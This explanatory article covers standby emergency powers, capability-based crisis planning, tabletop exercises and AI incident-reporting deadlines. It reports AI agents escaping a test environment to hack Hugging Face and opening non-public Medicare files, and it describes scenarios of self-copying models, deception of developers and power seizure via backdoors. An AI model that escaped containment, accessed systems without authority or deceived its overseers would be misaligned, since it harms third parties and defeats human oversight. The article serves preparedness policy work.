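# Standby Emergency Powers and Contingency Planning for AI Crises

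## What standby emergency powers are, and why AI raises the question

A standby emergency power, also called a dormant power, is a legal power that stays unused until a stated condition arises or an official activates it. Legislatures create these powers because a war or a banking collapse may leave no time to pass an ordinary bill, and because they prefer to decide calmly, in advance, what a government may do. Contingency planning is the administrative side of the same work, in which officials decide beforehand who will act, in what order, and whom they will call. In the past few years, researchers and some politicians have asked whether governments need both for a sudden emergency that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or makes worse. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), an international group of AI experts that included the computer scientist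 Andrew Yao signed a statement in September 2024 urging governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness".

By 1973, United States federal law had accumulated some 470 provisions that gave the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency, according to a Senate committee count cited in the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019). The vast majority lay dormant until a president declared an emergency. Other American emergency laws need no declaration. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the government direct industry in the national defense, is permanently available.

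### Powers, plans and channels

A government can prepare legal powers, response plans and channels of contact, and it may well have one of these without the others.

Some emergency powers are already law and can be used once an official declares an emergency. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the legal basis for many American sanctions, a president who declares a national emergency may restrict foreign transactions. Other laws name a trigger, a condition that must hold before anyone may use the power. A British water company, for example, may ban garden hosepipes only when it faces a serious shortage of water. Congress set a condition on a more serious power in 1792, when it let the president call out the militia against an insurrection but required him first to issue a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. George Washington issued this warning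 in August 1794 to people who were violently resisting a tax on whiskey, and took command of the troops only when the resistance continued.

A reserve bill is a draft law that officials prepare in advance and ask the legislature to pass if the crisis comes. Diplomats do the same with treaties. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, gives the example of an American-led text on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. The text was ready for years before enough governments wanted it, and then quickly became part of the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

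In practice, these forms differ in who makes the last decision. When a power takes effect on a declaration, the official who declares the emergency is usually the one who then uses the power. A written trigger, if worded precisely enough, gives a court or an opposition party a standard for checking the official's claim. A reserve bill leaves the decision to the legislature, but the response must wait for the vote. These categories overlap, since a law that applies "in an emergency" also has a trigger, though a very loose one.

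Response plans set out what officials will do with the powers they have. A playbook is a response plan for a particular kind of incident, listing tasks in order and who is responsible for each. Plans depend heavily on law. Mason writes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that nobody could have designed or carried out the 1939 edition of Britain's War Book, the government's manual for moving from peace to war, without existing emergency powers and a series of earlier War Books going back to 1911. China's Emergency Response Law sets out a general scheme of prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and TC260, a national standards committee, has adopted those four phases for AI. In the United States, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, recommends contingency plans for AI risks so that policy can move faster, and regular rehearsals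 that include the companies.

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make companies report AI incidents, but they do not fill this gap. The Future Society, a non-profit group that works on AI governance, points out that "reporting is not response" and that no American federal plan covers what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Communication channels are the cheapest preparation for an emergency, but governments tend to build them late. Moscow and Washington set up the best-known example, their hotline, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them the need for one. An AI emergency would require lines to private firms as well as between governments because, as Chatham House notes, private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed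 at least one government hotline with staff who could recognise an AI emergency from a caller's description. In one of the paper's scenarios, worried employees at an AI company might warn the government, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

### What would count as an AI crisis

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, as happens each time someone sends a chatbot a question. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computers in its data centres, and AI developers and their customers do much of their work on these computers.

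These terms identify where a government could intervene. It can order a developer to stop inference, or a cloud provider to cut off a customer. It cannot recall weights that have already been copied elsewhere, which is why Wasil and colleagues warn that a theft or leak of weights may significantly undermine any response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Readers can use this scenario to test their own government's preparedness by asking who would detect the copying today, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency compel the cloud provider to act.

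Not every AI failure is an emergency. The Congressional Research Service lists four aspects of a legal emergency: it is sudden and of unknown length, it threatens life or well-being, someone perceives it as an emergency, and it requires immediate action that existing rules don't fully cover. Perception is the difficult aspect for AI because everyone can see a flood, but the first people to notice an AI emergency may be a dozen engineers at the company responsible for it.

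Mengesha and colleagues sort the most severe threats into four classes, which also serve as a working definition of an AI crisis.

*Loss of control* means an AI system acting outside its operators' authority in a way they cannot promptly stop. There is disagreement about how severe this must be to count. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that more than 30 governments and international bodies support with expert nominees, reserves the term for cases where nobody controls the system and there is "no clear path to regaining control". An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might spot such events, called the term "poorly defined to date". Read literally, it covers even a chatbot that breaks one of its own safety rules. Apollo Research therefore uses three bands: "deviation" for harm below the level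 of a national crisis, "bounded" loss of control for severe damage that is difficult but still possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control for damage that is maximal and permanent.

Emergency powers are mainly useful for AI incidents of intermediate severity. A misbehaving chatbot doesn't require emergency law, and in the most severe incidents a shutdown order would come too late. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that where regaining control would be impossible, the only sensible option is to invest now in resilience, so that an AI system would have less to attack.

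*AI-aided cyberattack* covers people or states that use AI to break into computer systems. The obvious fear is damage to power, payments or hospitals, but less severe forms already occur. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors, some linked to states, use AI tools to assist their operations. This class overlaps with the previous one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, without a human attacker choosing the target. According to CNAS, this was the first publicly known case of its kind.

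In an *AI-aided biological attack*, somebody uses a model to help develop a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. That is weaker than evidence that they would. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, users bypass the safeguards of a model that is already public, and the government must work out how to limit access to it.

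*Seizure of power with AI's help* is the least familiar of the four. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, and some of them may refuse or talk. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario without that obstacle, in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted, unsupervised access to their firm's next system and over time turn it to their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes another route, in which plotters could use a hidden backdoor or instructions planted by an insider to capture armed forces that depend on AI.

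Governments are better prepared for some AI crises than for others. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated whether a competent government could field various responses without special preparation. They found that it could draw some of what it needs from existing institutions in cyber and biological scenarios, but much less in scenarios involving loss of control or seizure of power. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and did the rating themselves, so the result is only a first indication. It is plausible, though, because states have had computer-emergency teams and public-health agencies for decades, but have nothing comparable for an AI system that its own developer cannot stop.

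### The case for preparing early, and the worry about it

The basic argument for preparing in advance is that an ordinary statute takes months at best, which may be too slow in a crisis. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told TIME in September 2025 that in a serious incident ministers might need to act "perhaps within hours" and could find themselves pulling levers that were "not really attached to anything". Shane argued in a report that month that the British government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis, according to the lawyer Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. He proposed, among other things, a power to restrict public access to AI models in an emergency.

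Early preparation also eases what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on AI too soon, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. With a standby power, the legislature can decide now who may do what, and officials can wait to act until there is evidence of a particular danger. This appeals even to people who dislike regulation, because the power usually imposes nothing on anyone.

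Legislators also tend to write broad bills just after a disaster, because they are frightened and don't want to be blamed for leaving a gap. Analysts at CNAS have a related fear, that a catastrophic AI accident could set off a public backlash like the one that held back nuclear energy for decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In the historical cases in the Chatham House paper, crises sped up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely created new ones, which is another reason to prepare in advance. Little is lost by preparing if the crisis never comes. Mengesha and colleagues think a government could name a lead institution for each class of crisis, and check its contacts with companies and allies, at almost no cost to the budget.

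That last argument is much better for plans and telephone lists than for powers, which carry a risk that doesn't appear in a budget, that of being used for something else. Whoever holds a power in ten years may use it for purposes that the people who voted for it would have rejected, without having to ask them. For example, the June 2026 order that took two models of the AI company Anthropic offline rested on export-control law, which legislators wrote to govern what leaves the country.

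AI sharpens this worry because uncertainty about the crisis is a reason both to have a standby power and to word it loosely. If no one can say what the crisis will look like, a narrow trigger may miss it, and a broad one will also cover other situations. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin described emergencies as conditions too unstable to be "dealt with according to rule". If he was right, someone has to use their judgement instead, and American experience gives some reason to ask who. From the First World War onwards, presidents could activate standby laws by proclamation. Some proclamations confined the emergency to one area of policy, and others set no limit. The political scientist Albert Sturm wrote in 1949 that a president's authority "is largely determined by the President himself". Congress curbed the use of such proclamations in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which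 requires a president to name the laws that a declaration activates.

The fourth class of crisis, a seizure of power, is harder still because the people plotting it may be in office, whereas the government is the rescuer in the first three. They could use an emergency power to commandeer AI companies, or to shut down every advanced system except the one they control. Some supporters of standby powers acknowledge this risk. Chatham House wants contingency powers to activate automatically on triggers defined beforehand in law, with judicial limits and strict transparency, so that governments can act quickly without creating "a regime of exception". A sceptic can answer that the same officials will interpret the trigger, and that judges tend to be slowest when emergency powers are in use.

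## Choosing which AI crises to plan for, and rehearsing the plans

A government cannot plan for every emergency, so most officials start from a risk register, a list of possible disasters scored for likelihood and damage. They then plan mainly for those that score high on both. This works tolerably well for floods, because hydrologists have decades of river levels to estimate from.

Planners for AI crises have no data comparable to those river levels. Mengesha and colleagues point out that experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and that new abilities can appear abruptly. If the estimated likelihood of a crisis could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, its place in the ranking means very little.

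Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the country's public risk register, excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that assessors rate as less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Some forecasts now put the likelihood of extreme AI risks well above that threshold, but the assessment would still exclude a crisis that nobody expects within two years. British officials class AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually adds to other problems, so the register has no entry for a sudden AI emergency.

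Planning for the highest-ranked risk can also fail. An influenza pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, and the government prepared for one, even drafting a pandemic bill. But those preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that planning for the likeliest scenario is a poor strategy. That is a little harsh, since some preparations for influenza would help against any respiratory virus. But this supports their wider argument, because general abilities, such as tracing contacts or finding hospital beds, are what carry over from one disaster to another.

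### Planning by capability

In capability-based planning, planners write many different scenarios, ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, and invest in the abilities that keep coming up. American defence planners have used this method since the early 2000s. The Department of Homeland Security later used 15 national scenarios to draw up its Target Capabilities List, but 12 of the 15 involved terrorism, and the list was also skewed toward terrorism. In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to AI, with rules meant to at least make such bias visible.

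The team begins with four classes of crisis: loss of control, AI-aided cyberattack, AI-aided biological attack and seizure of power. For each class, it sets three axes with two possible values each, then looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. If several fit, it takes the most severe. For cyberattack, the axes are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether a human approves the decisive action or the system acts alone. Loss of control has different axes, including whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves. A full set would have 32 scenarios, but the pilot library has 28 or 29 (the paper gives both figures). Each scenario gets a severity score, S, of 1 for a national disaster, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence.

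The team then lists 65 capabilities, each as a function and a target. For example, "contain × deployment" means that a government can cut off the public's access to a model.

Next comes the rating of each capability against each scenario. Raters answer three yes/no questions, which the method calls gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government use it in time without having prepared specially?
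- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing else can take its place?

Raters also score effectiveness (E) and externalities (X) from 1 to 3. Effectiveness runs from negligible to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities are the side effects of the government's own action, and run from money and effort alone to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. Raters give their reasons before their scores. They also have to fix the moment when the government acts, since a cut-off order might work in the first hour and be useless a week later. By convention, they use the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know of it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.

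A government then picks a decision rule and reads its priorities off the matrix. The no-regret rule looks for capabilities that help in many futures without doing much damage. The insurance rule looks for those that nothing can replace in the severe cases. For a capability *c*, each rule counts the scenarios *s* that pass its tests:

$$\text{No-regret}(c) = |\{s : A = 1,\ E \geq 2,\ X \leq 2\}|$$

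$$\text{Insurance}(c) = |\{s : N = 1,\ E \geq 2,\ S \geq 2\}|$$

The insurance rule puts no limit on side effects, so it can recommend a measure that does serious harm. The table below applies both rules to four scenarios and three capabilities. The ratings are invented for illustration and do not come from the pilot. An N or a D in a cell means the capability passes that gate.

| Capability | Unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers (S = 3) | Criminals use a public model against hospitals (S = 1) | Users bypass a public model's safeguards to work on a pathogen (S = 2) | Executive uses an unreleased system to seize power (S = 2) | No-regret | Insurance |
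|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise a lead agency | E2, X1, N, D | E2, X1, D | E2, X1, D | E1, X1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cut off computing power | E3, X2, N | E1, X2, D | not applicable | E2, X3, N | 1 | 2 |
| Suspend public access to a model | not applicable | E2, X2 | E3, X2, N | not applicable | 2 | 1 |

Mobilising a lead agency comes first under the no-regret rule, and cutting off computing power comes first under the insurance rule. The rankings differ because of one cell, the cut-off in the seizure-of-power scenario. That cell has X = 3 because shutting down a whole company's computers would also take services away from customers who have no part in the plot. The no-regret rule therefore drops the cell, while the insurance rule counts it because nothing else would stop the executive.

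Planners use the D gate, which appears in neither formula, to decide which of their chosen capabilities need work now. In both scenarios where the cut-off counts as insurance, the government could not improvise it during the crisis, so it would need the legal power and the contacts at cloud providers beforehand.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. They conclude from this that a government could start work before it has settled how much risk it will accept.

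The rules may agree partly because four of the paper's five set the same bar for effectiveness, E ≥ 2. The fifth counts only capabilities that change the course of the crisis, E = 3, and produces a different ranking. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualifies in just 4% of scenarios, and "contain × deployment" comes first with 32%. So whether coordination or containment should come first depends on whether a government wants measures that often help a bit or measures that occasionally decide the outcome.

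The pilot also found a larger gap between what the scenarios demand and what a government could improvise for loss of control (62%) and seizure of power (57%) than for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%). In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, and the researchers warn that a government with only part of the set "may effectively hold nothing". If that is right, it weakens their advice to fix coordination first because it is cheap, since in the worst scenarios a well-coordinated government with no means of containment would still fail.

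These results don't deserve much weight yet. The researchers describe their ranking as tentative and say that a full matrix would take thousands of expert judgements. The method also still depends partly on prediction. Counting every scenario equally is a way of weighting them, so whoever chooses the scenarios for the library determines much of the result. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that their method identifies which capabilities a government should hold but not when to invest in them.

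### Two reviews of American readiness

Two earlier American studies looked for gaps more directly. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote a plausible scenario for each of three threats and asked how the federal government would detect and respond to it, and what was missing. The threats were a loss of control, foreign theft of model weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

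The loss-of-control story is the most detailed. A company uses its new system to automate much of its own AI research. Its evaluators find that the system may soon be able to hack out of the company's secure research space, and they admit that they could not tell if it were lying to them. The company continues because it fears that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Some national security officials have heard of such scenarios but rank them below other threats.

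The study drew ten recommendations from these stories, including regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, auditors stationed inside the companies like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, a dedicated emergency unit, and written plans with triggers. It noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risk. Mengesha and colleagues complain that work of this kind examines one class of crisis in depth and ignores the rest, which is unfair to a study that covered three. Their better objection is that the scenarios were picked by hand. The 2024 study used plausibility as its standard, which many threats meet.

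In November 2025, CNAS organised its review by government function rather than by threat, examining how well officials can see what is coming, how fast they can change policy, and how they would respond to an incident. It noted that a federal rule typically takes two to three years from proposal to final implementation. In the 180 days between President Trump's order for an AI Action Plan and the plan's delivery in July 2025, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. CNAS found that the plan improved information sharing but provided no way to change policy quickly when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

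Wasil had raised almost the same problem about the approach of the previous administration, which had very different views on AI regulation. He noted in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, a Georgetown Security Studies Review essay on the lessons of pandemic planning, that President Biden's 2023 executive order directed agencies to test models for dangerous abilities but did not specify what to do if a test found them.

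Plans can go out of date. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan dates from 2016 and went eight years without substantive revision. The government published a draft update in late 2024 but had still not adopted it by November 2025. CNAS therefore wants a standing group of agencies to write and keep updating "policy playbooks", which would list the legal authorities available for each danger and who must be told as the danger grows. It also wants a board that would investigate AI incidents and have the power to demand evidence. The closest precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, completed three major investigations but could not compel companies to cooperate. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

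Federal work has progressed since then, though it seems to be at an early stage. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a May 2026 presentation by staff of the government's standards institute and its AI testing body, CAISI, is subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space".

### Rehearsing the plans

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an unfolding incident and the people who would handle it talk through what they would do. On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise brought together more than 50 experts, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's security network. They worked through a cyber incident in a system that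 used AI. CNAS lists the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir among the participants, and says observers from four allied countries attended.

In September 2024, CISA used a second exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. The finished playbook came out in January 2025 and covers how companies can voluntarily share information with the agency. The two exercises were useful rehearsals because they led to a document that people had already tried to use. But they dealt with a fairly familiar kind of security incident, and a voluntary playbook is of little help if a company refuses to cooperate.

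The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has run stranger scenarios. In its "Day After" exercises, ten to 16 people spend two hours playing senior officials who must advise the president. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

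In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. Players in all four runs got stuck on who was responsible, because the best responses to the possible attackers were incompatible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter China around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI system, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Many players thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible.

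They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but did not know how. They had no list of which systems were most exposed, doubted that the government could coordinate a shutdown, and resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In one run, someone pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks everyone planned to use for coordination. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether to encourage citizens to destroy suspect robots.

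The players could agree on steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They called these no-regret options. The pilot's no-regret rule applies the same idea across many scenarios, while the players applied it to several possible attackers in one scenario.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a rival developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, and the ministers lost their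 leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

Many of the problems were basic. Ministers had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent their time debating whether they were in one. They had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they relied on the developer's account. No agency had a baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to matter. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that their own government had backed the wrong company. That last difficulty would be easy to miss in a written plan, and it could arise elsewhere because several governments now support national AI firms.

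RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes another scenario, which RAND played seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. In it, China exploits American anger about jobs lost to AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence in time to act. They also saw that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

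Lawmakers and AI companies have also been rehearsing. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, July 2026) describes an exercise in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. AI companies are privately working through scenarios in which a rogue system disrupts banks, telecommunications, or power and water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays reporting by Axios. One question in those scenarios is how to educate Congress after a major incident, and it would be useful to include lawmakers in that discussion.

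### What an exercise can and cannot show

Exercises are good at exposing gaps in what people assumed was in place. Ministers who spend half an hour of an afternoon's exercise arguing about whether they face a crisis learn that they need a threshold for what counts as one. Participants also meet the people they would have to call in a real crisis. Smith and colleagues defend games as a way to explore problems whose structure nobody understands yet, a description that fits most AI crises.

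An exercise doesn't show how likely its scenario is, and its findings depend heavily on its designers' choices. The Robot Insurgency players concluded that the government needs to trace attacks faster, after an exercise in which the designers withheld the attacker's identity. Their difficulty was real, since the possible responses conflicted. But they would have listed different needs if everyone had known the culprit at once and the company had refused to cooperate. Similarly, a British influenza plan could have worked perfectly in every rehearsal and still failed to prepare anyone for a virus that spread without symptoms.

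Talking through a response also doesn't test whether officials could reach the right engineer at a cloud provider at three in the morning, or whether the order they have drafted has a legal basis. Wasil and colleagues therefore asked for regular drills, so that officials could find out whether the plans work and fix them if they don't. Even for ordinary cyber incidents, practitioners complain about exercises without a clear purpose. One security researcher interviewed in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* called them "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The usual remedy is to decide beforehand how to measure success, for example by how long it takes for the right person to hear about the incident.

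The published AI exercises rarely measure anything of that kind, so they cannot show that a plan improves a response. A follow-up proposed at RAND may come closer. Smith and colleagues want to run Robot Insurgency again and give players a way to trace the attack quickly, or a ready-made playbook to criticise. If those groups choose differently from the first four, that would be some evidence that preparation changes decisions. But with a dozen players in each run, it would be hard to tell the effect of a playbook from the effect of having different players.

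## Incident reports and the triggers for emergency action

In an exercise, a facilitator announces the incident, but in a real emergency someone has to notice it and then find an official who can act. Incident reporting laws now cover part of this process, mostly the steps after a company already knows what has happened.

### Who notices, and who has to report

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo to Congress, divides the people who handle reports of AI dangers into finders, coordinators and defenders. Finders, such as company staff, hired testers and independent researchers, are the first to see a danger. A coordinator collects and sorts their reports, then sends them to defenders, the companies and agencies that can respond. In the memo's example, a company finds that its new model can discover and exploit security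 holes in simulated networks without help. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the finding and contracts with the company to look for the same holes in real infrastructure, so that operators can patch them.

The memo proposed the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, as coordinator. At the time, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report test results to the bureau, and the memo warned that the next administration might drop the requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. American developers' reporting duties now come mainly from the states.

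California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and makes them report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the term covers:

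- unauthorised access to model weights, or a loss of control, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The definition in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if the evasion threatens harm on that scale. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that this is a high bar. An AI agent that hacks a company and injures nobody will usually fall below it, unless it also deceived its developer. In September 2026, after several such hackings, Governor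 Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

People outside the company who discover an incident are in a weaker position. In California, members of the public, presumably including a hacked company, may report an incident. But the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, according to the text of the section at Counsel Stack. Outside testers often see a model before anyone else does, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation. The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 want to protect contractors and former employees too.

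The office can forward a developer's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but LawAI finds it unclear what consequences would follow. SB 53 does not assign anyone to decide whether a report describes an emergency, and it does not authorize the office to order a company to do anything.

### The deadlines and what starts each clock

| Rule | Status | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
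|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer "discovering" the incident, or discovering the imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| California, November 2026 recommendations | Advice; a bill is in draft | 48 hours instead of 15 days; 24 hours also reported | Press accounts name no new starting point | State government |
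| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determining that an incident occurred | State government |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becoming aware of the incident | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Law, with a voluntary code | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | Under the code, the company becoming aware of its model's involvement | The EU's AI Office |
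| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Proposed in Congress | 15 days | Broadband Breakfast's account names no starting point | Department of Homeland Security |

The 48-hour figure comes from CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel's report has no legal force, but Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

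All the starting points in the table depend on what the company knows, not on when the incident happened. That is reasonable, because a company cannot report an incident it doesn't know about, but it also gives the company a good deal of discretion over the starting point. SB 53 does not define "discover", so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, advises them to define the word themselves. A company could decide that it discovers an incident when a monitoring system raises an alert, when an engineer reads the alert, or when an investigation ends, and these moments may be weeks apart.

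New York's wording has a similar weakness, since a company can be slow to make a determination. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter because the reporting period also began when a developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A 15-day limit that starts at reasonable belief could produce an earlier report than a 48-hour limit that starts only after an investigation is finished.

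Short deadlines mean that early reports will contain mistakes, but SB 53 already allows a developer to amend its report later, which makes a quick and incomplete first report less risky for the company.

Congress may change all of these state deadlines. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws. In California, developers may follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the state's Office of Emergency Services finds that it is at least roughly as strict.

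### Testing the deadlines on two incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The other incident went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, but the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

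The next table gives what the reporting deadlines would have been if each rule had covered both incidents and counted from discovery. For Medicare, it uses the first and last days of August as limits.

| Deadline | Hugging Face, discovered 20 July | Medicare, if discovered 1 August | Medicare, if discovered 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (recommended in California) | 22 July | 3 August | 2 September |
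| 72 hours (New York) | 23 July | 4 August | 3 September |
| 15 days (California today) | 4 August | 16 August | 15 September |
| What happened | Public announcement on 21 July | Government informed on 10 September | Government informed on 10 September |

None of the deadlines would have sped up the Hugging Face announcement, because OpenAI went public within a day of finding out. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay.

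A 48-hour rule would have brought the Medicare report forward by at least eight days, and perhaps by more than five weeks. The current 15-day rule would have helped only if OpenAI learned of the access before 26 August. But most of the delay, between 44 and 74 of the 84 days, came before OpenAI discovered the access.

SB 53 would probably not have applied to either incident because nobody died or was injured, though its category for models that deceive their developer leaves some doubt. Even if it had applied, a Californian report might not have reached Australia. Foreign governments are not on the list of bodies to which the state may forward reports, so the Australian government would have had to hear from the US federal government or OpenAI.

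The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas this attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The exclusion spares testers from filing a report each time they deliberately provoke bad behaviour. The bill could end the exclusion when a test reaches somebody else's servers, since it is then no longer only a test.

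Earlier detection would have helped in both cases. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents were escaping the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the allegation is true, a duty to report escapes that harmed nobody would have given the state a warning before 11 July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company has also promised to spend more on intervening quickly when its models misbehave. That addresses the right delay, but outsiders cannot yet check whether OpenAI is keeping the promise.

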